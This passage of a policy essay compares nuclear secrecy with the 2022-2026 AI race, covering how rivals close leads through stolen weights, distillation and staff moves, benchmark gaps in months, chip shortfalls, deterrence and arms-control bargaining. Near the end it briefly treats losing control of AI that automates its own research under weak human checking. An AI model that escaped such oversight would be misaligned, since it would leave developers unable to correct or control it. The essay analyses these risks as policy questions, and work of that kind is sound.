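Defenders of secrecy can accept all these costs and reply that delaying an enemy is worth more. To test this, one has to estimate two delays. Suppose secrecy slows the rival by *r* months and its owner by *h* months. The lead then grows by *r − h* months. But a longer lead can still be a bad bargain, because the owner also loses the use of its own invention for a while. If a month of delay to the rival is worth *B*, a month of delay at home costs *H*, and lost products and research cost *L*, secrecy is worthwhile only if

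*B × r > H × h + L*

Suppose that secrecy delays the rival by 12 months and the owner by 6, and that each month the owner loses matters three times as much as each month the rival loses, as it might during a war. The owner's lead grows by 6 months. But if a month's delay to the rival is worth one unit, the owner gains 12 units and loses 18, before counting *L*. If the rival's delay were 24 months, secrecy would be worthwhile as long as *L* was less than 6.

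Gross's methods can help estimate *L*, and comparing similar teams under strict and loose rules would help estimate *h*. Estimating *r* requires the rival's own records, which can show whether the missing information was on its critical path. *B* depends on what a lead is good for, which patent studies cannot settle. Gross did not estimate how long the orders delayed Germany or Japan, so his study measures part of the harm from wartime secrecy but not the benefit.

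The comparison also depends on how many things a government makes secret. Every order does some harm, but only those that keep something useful from a rival have a benefit. If one in 50 of the wartime orders did so, the average benefit of those 224 would have to be at least 50 times the harm done by an average order for the benefits to match the harm overall. Officials could have reduced the harm by lifting orders that no longer mattered, but one wrote in 1945 that their "natural tendency" was to be cautious and leave an order in force. In the files of the main research office, only 311 of 4,837 orders were marked as cancelled individually.

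Congress changed this in 1951 by making peacetime secrecy orders expire after a year unless an agency asked to renew them. The Patent Office has also become much more selective. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 new orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

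## 2022 to 2026: how long leads in AI have lasted

Historians could judge how much secrecy had delayed the Soviet bomb only after Russian archives opened. Leads in AI are easier to measure because most developers sell access to their models or give them away, so anyone can run the same tests on two models. On most such tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were about three to eight months behind the best American ones. The American lead over the Soviet Union was 49 months for the atomic bomb and 37 months for the two-stage hydrogen bomb.

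### How a rival catches up

| Route | What the rival gets | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Methods and results | The fission papers of 1939, the *Smyth Report* |
| Staff who change employers | Algorithmic insights and tacit knowledge | British scientists going home from Los Alamos |
| Stolen weights | A finished model | None, since stolen bomb drawings came without plutonium |
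| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities | None close, though fallout gave away a little |
| Independent discovery | The idea | The Soviet two-stage bomb |

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, so later competitors started with much of the basic science. Companies now publish less about their best models, but releasing a model still shows rivals what is possible, as the American company OpenAI did with ChatGPT in November 2022.

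Algorithmic insights are ideas about how to build or train models better, and employees who leave a company can take them in their heads. Many are simple to state, such as which of several training methods worked, and a rival who learns them can skip the experiments that failed. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. Companies also compete hard for top researchers, so they can hardly isolate them as Groves isolated the staff of Los Alamos. It is hard to say how much this has shortened any particular lead, because people seldom record what they brought with them.

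A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are easy to copy. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte each, they would fit on a single hard drive, taking up 2.8 terabytes. A thief who copied them would have a working model at once, whereas the Soviet Union had the design of the Nagasaki bomb for four years before it had the plutonium to build one.

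Many developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight. To test DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own copy on Nvidia chips in the cloud.

But running a model for many people takes a lot of chips. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Someone who stole a model but had few chips would have the same problem.

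Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the answers, and adjusts its own model to give similar ones. If *x* is a question and *y* the stronger model's answer, training tries to reduce

*loss = −log P(y given x)*

averaged over all the questions, where *P* is the probability that the weaker model gives that answer. The loss is zero if the weaker model is certain to answer the same way, and it grows as that becomes less likely. The rival never sees the weights, and it gets only the abilities that the answers display. It also needs a capable model of its own to start with. Distillation can bring a rival close to the leader, but a model that only imitates another is unlikely to pass it.

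### Thefts and security levels

In the best-known prosecution for AI theft, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024 with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Such files resemble the plant drawings of Oak Ridge. They could help someone build a data centre, but not run Google's models.

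Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for protecting weights. AI Frontiers describes the lowest as enough to stop hobby hackers and untargeted attacks. The middle levels protect against criminal groups, insiders and routine operations by capable states. The highest has to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's best espionage agencies, which may have more than 1,000 specialists and work for years. Such an agency can recruit employees and tamper with equipment as well as break into computers.

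Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, said in May 2025 that there was no reliable way to stop someone from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. If that was right, no company that sold online access to its best model had then reached the report's highest security level. Nevo thought the strictest rules needed to apply only to small groups, because most staff do not need to read the full weights. This would make security much cheaper than it was at Los Alamos. But it would protect only the weights, and researchers outside those groups would still take algorithmic insights with them when they left.

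### Measuring the gap

Several groups have used test results to estimate leads in months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) included tests that CAISI had not published. Two studies cover only hacking skills: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In the table, closed models are those whose developers keep the weights private.

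| Comparison | Measured by | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Closed and open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 on average, or 6 by a stricter test |
| American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 |
| Closed and open-weight models at hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 |
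| Closed models and the Chinese GLM-5.3 at hacking, 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 |
| Closed and open-weight models by length of task, September 2026 | Mozilla | About 4.4 |
| Closed and open-weight models, December 3, 2026 | Raschka | About 3 |

The American companies Meta and Amazon have published model weights, and some Chinese companies keep theirs private. But the best open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models was nearly the same as the gap between Chinese and American models.

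Epoch AI calculates its four-month estimate day by day. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This is a lenient test for the open model, and requiring a higher score outright gives the six months in the table.

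The length of a lead also depends on the date it is counted from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 points on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. K2.6 was eight months behind if the gap is counted from GPT-5, which it narrowly beat, or five months behind if it is counted from Gemini 3 Pro, which had already scored higher. Both counts are reasonable, and choices like this probably explain some of the disagreement in the table.

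CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and assumes that the chance of success is

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))*

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Each additional 200 points on its scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than 12 times as high. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

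DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of the difference came from the choice of tests. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. V4 scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics competitions, within three points of GPT-5.5. It scored 46% on a mostly private reasoning test, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5, and 44% on CAISI's unpublished programming test, compared with 78%. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are better evidence of what a model can do.

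Small differences in score can be misleading, because when both models are near the top of a test, a few points can stand for many months of work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The gap was 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The German broadcaster DW makes the lead look too long when it describes China as having gone from up to five years behind to a few months. Epoch AI's largest gap since 2023 is 14 months, so five years can only refer to an earlier period.

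### Dated pairs

Raschka matches each open-weight model with the first closed model to reach its score, then counts the days from the closed model's release to the day the open weights became public. The dates below come from those counts.

| Closed model | Available from | Open-weight model | Weights public | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 130 |
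| Probably OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | About July 27, 2026 | 95 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | Amazon Ergo | December 1, 2026 | 175 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4, 2026 | 64 |

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely available model to reason at length before it answered. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released a comparable model 130 days after the o1 preview and 46 days after the full version, and published its weights and training method. OpenAI's secrecy therefore gained it at most about four months over DeepSeek. OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had distilled o1, but every competitor could also see from o1's release that this kind of training was worth attempting.

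Kimi K3 caused more alarm in July 2026. It beat Fable 5, then five weeks old, in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Shen reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks. By Raschka's broader measure, K3 was still behind Fable 5 and level with a model from April.

Kimi K3 was further behind on hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The assessment included only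 a few tests, so K3's overall score is uncertain, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

A better match for Fable 5 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had passed Fable 5's score by the time its own weights came out in November, 148 days after Fable 5's release. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights on the first day would therefore have had, for at most five months, a model better than any available for free. The thief could have gained more by using the model to speed up its own research in that time.

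Differences between companies can be as large as the measured difference between the United States and China, so nationality alone may not explain why a model lags. Amazon is an American company that can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, yet its Ergo model was about three months behind that of Moonshot, a Chinese company.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. If a leader keeps a model to itself for some time before releasing it, and its rival does the same, then

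*real lead = public gap + leader's delay − rival's delay*

If a rival releases a matching model four months after the leader, but the leader had held its model back for four months and the rival for one, the real lead is seven months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and in June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Counting from April instead of June would add about two months to the lag of any model that matched Fable 5. Moonshot offered K3 as a paid service 11 days before it was due to release the weights, so its own delay was at least 11 days.

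Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low for this reason, and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not look for the best way to use each one. AISI also found that the gap in hacking, which was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. Its comparison came too early to show how soon open models would match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

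Outsiders cannot easily tell how long a company has held a model back. American analysts had a similar difficulty with the Soviet bomb, which they assumed was far off because they could not see the reactor.

### How much distillation explains

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. OpenAI made a similar suggestion about DeepSeek-R1, but the evidence on K3 indicates that distillation explains only part of its success. Fable 5 became public only 37 days before K3 appeared. Moonshot had probably done most of K3's training by the time Fable 5 came out, so answers from Fable 5 could have influenced only the last stages, although Moonshot could have used older models for longer. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* concludes that distillation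 from Claude, Anthropic's family of models, clearly contributed to K3's success but accounts for nowhere near all of it. It adds that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models. This shows that K3 was not a sudden leap, but it does not rule out distillation, which may have helped the earlier models too.

According to The Decoder, K3's weakness at hacking supports the accusation that Moonshot distilled American models. The public versions of those models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so distilling them would yield few examples of hacking. But K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot had put less work into hacking or had prepared it mainly for well-known benchmarks.

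### Chips and what they are worth in time

Making chips requires factories, which take far longer to build than a secret takes to leak. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A shortage of chips now limits Chinese developers in somewhat the same way that a shortage of uranium limited Kurchatov.

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that it will produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus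 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the world's largest. They expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Neither figure compares the two countries, because Horinger and Colossus 2 are single sites and Nvidia and Huawei are single companies. A country could have many smaller sites, and each country has other chip designers. Chinese firms also rent foreign chips over the internet, and these would not appear in a satellite image of China. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a summary by the Russian technology site ServerNews of figures from the *South China Morning Post*, puts this remote capacity at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

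To turn a gap in computing power into time, one has to know how fast it is growing. If the leader has *R* times as much as its rival, and both grow *g*-fold each year, the rival will have what the leader has today after

*T = log R / log g* years

If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year for both sides, a tenfold gap equals log 10 / log 2.5, or about 2.5 years. By the same calculation, the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 equals 2.9 years, and the gap between Huawei and Nvidia equals 3.5 years. Mozilla's estimate for models also fits this formula. Closed models could do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and that length was doubling every 5.5 months, which gives a gap of 4.4 months.

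The gaps between models are much shorter than those between chips, partly because a developer needs less computing power each year to reach the same result. Suppose both sides' computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, and better methods, available to both, cut the computing power needed to a third each year. Together these amount to a 7.5-fold improvement a year, so a rival with a tenth of the chips is only 14 months behind. If the rival also devotes three times as large a share of its chips to developing models, the effective gap falls to 3.3-fold and the lag to seven months. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a country can have far fewer chips than its rival and still be only several months behind.

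Secrecy about methods could lengthen the lead. If the rival started with equally good methods but then improved them only 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, it would need 21 months instead of 14 to reach the leader's present level. Keeping methods secret is worth more to a company that also has more chips, because its rival cannot make up for poorer methods with more computing power.

Benchmarks that test one copy of a model also don't measure how many copies a company can run. With ten times as many chips, a company can run roughly ten times as many copies of the same model. In July, Moonshot had a model close to the best in the world but could not serve everyone who wanted to pay for it.

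In November 2026 the American government and AI companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh suggests that the American lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper limit. These are forecasts, and Raschka's measurement of December 3 still shows a gap of three months. Any effect would appear only in models that Chinese developers train under the new restrictions. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell whether chips or distillation mattered more, because access to both tightened in the same month.

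## 2014 to 2026: what a temporary lead in AI could buy

The American lead in AI is short, but some AI researchers and officials think that a lead of a few months could permanently decide the balance of power. They often cite the atomic bomb as the precedent.

### How the bomb became a model for AI strategy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. He argued that whether any project got such a lead would depend on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took years, several projects would probably reach that level at about the same time, but if it took days, the first might finish before the second had begun.

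Bostrom compared this with how long countries had taken to match each other's earlier technologies. In a table based on his, Ord puts the Soviet Union four years behind the United States with the fission bomb and one year behind with the intercontinental missile. He presumably counts from when the missiles entered service, because the Soviet Union was the first to test one. If leads in AI are as short as the one in missiles, the leader would stay ahead only if the change happened within about a year.

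By 2024 some people were treating the Manhattan Project as an example to follow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets so that the United States would have enough of a lead over China to spend some time on safety. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote him alongside Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

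In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence first. Three months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, in an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* points out that he could have compared it to the Apollo programme or the Human Genome Project, neither of which built a weapon. But the Genesis Mission's stated purpose is science, so it is weaker evidence that Washington wanted a race to superintelligence than the commission's proposal is.

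### If AI speeds up AI research

A lead in AI could be worth more than the atomic monopoly was. The strongest reason to think so is that AI may be able to do most of the research that produces better AI, whereas an atomic bomb could not help anyone design a better bomb.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine an AI that does first-rate AI research a hundred times as fast as a person. On paper, ten thousand copies would do the work of a million researchers. In their main example, they assume that overall progress becomes only ten times as fast, which would fit a decade of progress into a year.

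Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI takes over the research. If *s* is the increase in speed and *L* is the lead in years, then by the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader is ahead by

*gap = s × L*

years of progress at the former pace. With a tenfold increase and a six-month lead, that is 10 × 0.5, or five years. For comparison, only four years separate the release of ChatGPT from the models of late 2026.

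The lead is still only six months long. Once the rival's research is also ten times as fast, it will cover those five years of progress in six months. The lead grows only if the rival's research speeds up less than the leader's, or if the leader holds the rival back. A rival whose research became only five times as fast would need a year to cover the same ground, and would keep falling further behind. Faster research would therefore greatly increase the progress the leader made in six months, but the leader would still have to use it before the rival caught up.

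A tenfold increase may also be hard to reach, because researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments to run, and experiments need chips. If experiments take up a share *e* of the time and AI makes everything else *h* times as fast, the overall increase in speed is

*s = 1 / (e + (1 − e) / h)*

If experiments take up half of research time and AI does the rest a hundred times as fast, research becomes only about twice as fast, and the six-month lead is worth one year of progress instead of five. Research would become ten times as fast only if experiments took up no more than about 9% of the time. AI might find ways to learn more from fewer experiments, which would reduce *e*. But the ten thousand copies would compete with the experiments for chips.

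Hendrycks and colleagues partly support this objection themselves. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to make a model and its performance, and conclude that computing power matters most. If so, a company with a million automated researchers and no additional chips might gain less than they fear. The correlation is not conclusive, because methods also improved while computing power grew.

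Armed forces would also need time to turn better AI into better weapons. The military analyst Paul Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for about 1% of the American defence budget. He sees a competition to adopt AI rather than an arms race, and expects logistics to slow its use in physical warfare. The United States had the same problem with the atomic bomb, because few of its aircraft could carry one at first. Even with five years of progress in drone design, a country could not build many drones in six months. Cyberattacks are the main exception because they need no factories, and Scharre expects AI to spread fastest there.

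Theft could end the lead. A thief who copied an automated researcher could immediately run it on whatever chips were available, starting from the leader's latest position instead of six months behind. A thief with far fewer chips would probably fall behind again, so the leader's remaining advantage would depend mostly on its chips.

### Using the lead to dominate

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in anything short of nuclear war, perhaps with a cyberweapon that disabled a country's power and water supplies. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, for example by finding every missile submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down the missiles.

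Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage over Russia or China. It would be harder to achieve than anything the United States attempted between 1945 and 1949, when the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs. If a rival had 300 nuclear warheads and the leader could destroy each one with 99% reliability, an average of three would survive. The chance of destroying all 300 would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰) if the failures were independent. A 95% chance would require about 99.98% reliability from weapons the leader had never used together against a real opponent. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China and still be unwilling to risk losing a single major city.

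This arithmetic does not rule out a strategic monopoly, because superintelligence might solve problems that look impossible now. But it does show that a government would have to be very confident before it acted. In the late 1940s American officers knew what an atomic bomb did, and they still doubted that even a successful atomic offensive would make the Soviet Union surrender. A government with superintelligence would know less about what it could do.

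A lead used in this way could also endanger the country that had it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people controlling such an AI, whether in a company or the security services, would have as much power over their own country as over its rivals. A coup would become much easier, and a hurried secret project would leave little time to prevent one. The atomic bomb posed much less of this danger because it was useless for governing a country.

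### If the secrets hold

A rival that believed AI would give the leader a decisive advantage would have good reason to act before that happened. *The Manhattan Trap* takes its title from this problem. If rivals can steal the secrets of the leader's project, they will keep pace, and the leader will have paid for their progress as well as its own. If they can't steal them, they may attack the project before it succeeds.

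Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid a war. Its rivals might not realise what AI could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but others could watch its data centres, energy use and supply chains. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning the race and decide not to risk a war, but then the race would be close and the American lead too small to leave any time for safety.

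Katzke and Futerman leave out an important middle case. A lead can shrink without disappearing, and a rival that is a few months behind and hopes to catch up may prefer spying to war. The Soviet Union did roughly this in the 1940s, but the example is only partly reassuring because it had no means of destroying Hanford or Oak Ridge. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the players who fell behind regularly went to war. Players lose nothing by starting a war in a game, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do.

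Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack already deters the leading powers from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried, others would spy on its project, then sabotage it secretly, then attack it openly over computer networks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. They doubt that a government could avoid this by building underground, which would take three to five times as long and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

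This kind of deterrence would be harder to maintain than nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss, but a state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded, while guessing how close it was to success. A government that misjudged an AI project as badly as the CIA misjudged the Soviet bomb might act too late, or attack a data centre that only served ordinary customers.

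Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want rivals to see more of each other's work. They suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was keeping to agreed limits. On this view, a government might want to keep its methods and model weights secret while letting its rivals see what it was not building. The United States did almost the reverse after 1945, when it hid the size of its stockpile although Soviet spies had already obtained the design of the bomb.

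### How much security is worth having

Hendrycks and colleagues call security good enough to stop another superpower "implausible" and expect it would take years of extreme effort. They write that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would have trouble getting a security clearance. Removing these people would send much of the talent abroad, and the remaining researchers would have to move somewhere isolated. Katzke and Futerman add that gathering everything in one protected place would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

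These are good arguments against promising to deny secrets to China permanently, but weaker ones against trying to delay their loss, which was Groves's aim when he defended secrecy in 1945. Suppose Chinese agents would eventually steal an automated researcher whatever the company did, but tighter security could delay the theft from the first month to the sixth. With research ten times as fast, the company would make 50 months of progress at the former pace in those five months. But the agents would then steal a much better model, so the delay would help little unless the company had done something useful in the meantime.

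Tighter security also keeps out less capable thieves. Hendrycks and colleagues support it for this reason, and want protection against terrorists and against employees who would release a model on principle. They think publishing a model that could help make biological weapons might be worse than a rival government stealing it, because anyone could use the published model and nobody could take it back. A company can therefore justify considerable security even if it doesn't expect to stop the best intelligence services.

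Some of the harm from secrecy is hard to measure. Hatz cites a study of early nuclear diplomacy by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can damage a government's own deliberations and the trust it needs for cooperation. A rule that keeps researchers from discussing a dangerous result with colleagues elsewhere may delay both a rival and the discovery of a mistake.

### Using the lead for safety

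Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead mainly because it would leave time for safety work. A developer two years ahead could stop for a year to study a system it did not understand and still be first. Ord thinks the history of the atomic bomb is a reason not to rely on this. Even with security as good as at Los Alamos, he expects key ideas to leak within two months to two years, so rivals would be close behind and there would be almost no time for safety work. Researchers would therefore have to work on safety while building more powerful AI instead of saving it for the end.

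Ord's advice is sound, though the Soviet bomb supports it less directly than he suggests. The stolen design was of little use to the Soviets without plutonium, and a leak brings a rival close only if the rival has everything else it needs. Chinese AI developers have stayed within months of the Americans despite having far fewer chips, so Ord's warning applies better to AI than to the bomb.

He also considers the objection that Soviet spying depended on unusual conditions, above all the many communist sympathisers. He replies that people committed to open technology might play a similar role today, and guesses that spying will remain effective. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about AI researchers who think that everyone should have access to the technology, or that AI itself should be free.

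Automated research might make a short lead more useful for safety. If AI also made safety research ten times as fast, six months would be enough for five years of work at the former pace. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI would have to do some of this work, because safeguards would need to change as fast as the systems they were meant to control. But developers would then rely on AI they had not yet shown to be trustworthy. Thorough human checking would slow the research to human speed, and a developer with a rival six months behind would be tempted to skip it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely" if anyone runs fully automated research at full speed with existing safeguards.

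Fear of losing the race also changes how much risk a government will accept. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, American officials believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. Officials who care only about their own country's survival will go ahead. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept a risk of about three in a million that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The 10% risk in the example is more than 30,000 times as high.

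Safety research may not make a race safer. Hatz describes a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. In the model, a race is also especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. A large lead would reduce that danger, but nobody has one according to 2026 measurements.

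### Bargaining before the lead ends

The leader in AI could instead offer to limit its own project if its rivals limited theirs. It would have the most to offer while still ahead, as Stimson saw in September 1945 when he urged Truman to approach Moscow soon.

Whether such a bargain could last depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. With their numbers, the payoffs for one state are:

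| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Read in the usual way, their own table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round. That would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did, so trust would not matter, which is clearly not what they mean. With the payoffs above, if *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

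*10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)*

which is true if *p* is more than one in nine. Each state could therefore doubt the other a great deal and still keep to the agreement, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

This result depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone and winning. If winning were worth 8, a state would need to be at least 33% sure that its rival was holding back before it made sense to hold back too. If winning were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough. The choice would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would be better off if neither did. Katzke and Futerman put the value of winning low because of the dangers of war, loss of control and tyranny, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is. Someone who expects to control superintelligence and use it well could accept their reasoning and still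 choose to race.

They are fairly optimistic about checking compliance, because a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They admit that checking would be harder if developers could spread the work over many small sites or needed much less computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last, since armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. They would rather use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections.

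The terms might be an even bigger obstacle. Hatz cites Benjamin Boudreaux, who concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that a rival will see any proposal that locks in one country's lead as unfair. Boudreaux also argues that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. If he is right, the leader may have to give up part of its lead to get an agreement, or wait until the lead is gone.

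In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests letting countries buy the best AI chips if they accept safeguards and inspections. The United States and its allies would develop the most powerful AI together with private companies. He notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Access to chips would give other countries a reason to join, but a weaker one for China, which is trying to replace foreign chips with its own. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, so a government that began negotiating only when it was six months from superintelligence would have little chance of finishing in time.

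### How well the comparison holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. She found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for subjects such as deterrence, provides warnings about failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She also found broad agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons. But Hatz included only works that drew lessons from the nuclear case, so her sample leaves out many people who think there are none to draw.

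AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* takes that position, arguing that AI, with its many uses, is too different from nuclear technology for policy to be based on the comparison. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) objects that talk of an arms race makes AI seem like a contest only one country can win, when many could benefit from using it across their economies. If most of the gains come from using AI widely, a country six months behind in research but quicker to adopt the results could end up stronger.

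Gibbons compares the American president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons with the power of a few company heads to release AI models that other people might later use to cause great harm. She quotes two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. The US government never had to decide whether to sell atomic bombs to the public, but an AI company earns money by selling access to its models, even though this helps rivals catch up. A company that kept its best model secret to protect its lead would lose some of that income.

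The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks comparing AI with the Manhattan Project hides the influence of money. He cites a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, whereas many investors now depend on the AI boom. This makes it harder to use a lead to pause for safety work, since a long pause could ruin a company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres. Government ownership might remove some of that pressure, but would also make the project look more like a weapons programme to other countries.

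Tooze also complains that people choose comforting historical comparisons. They talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they remember that the West won the Cold War. The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is less comforting for anyone who hopes to use a lead in AI to dominate. But it is also an incomplete guide to the danger of AI, because it offers no precedent for a technology that might make its own decisions.
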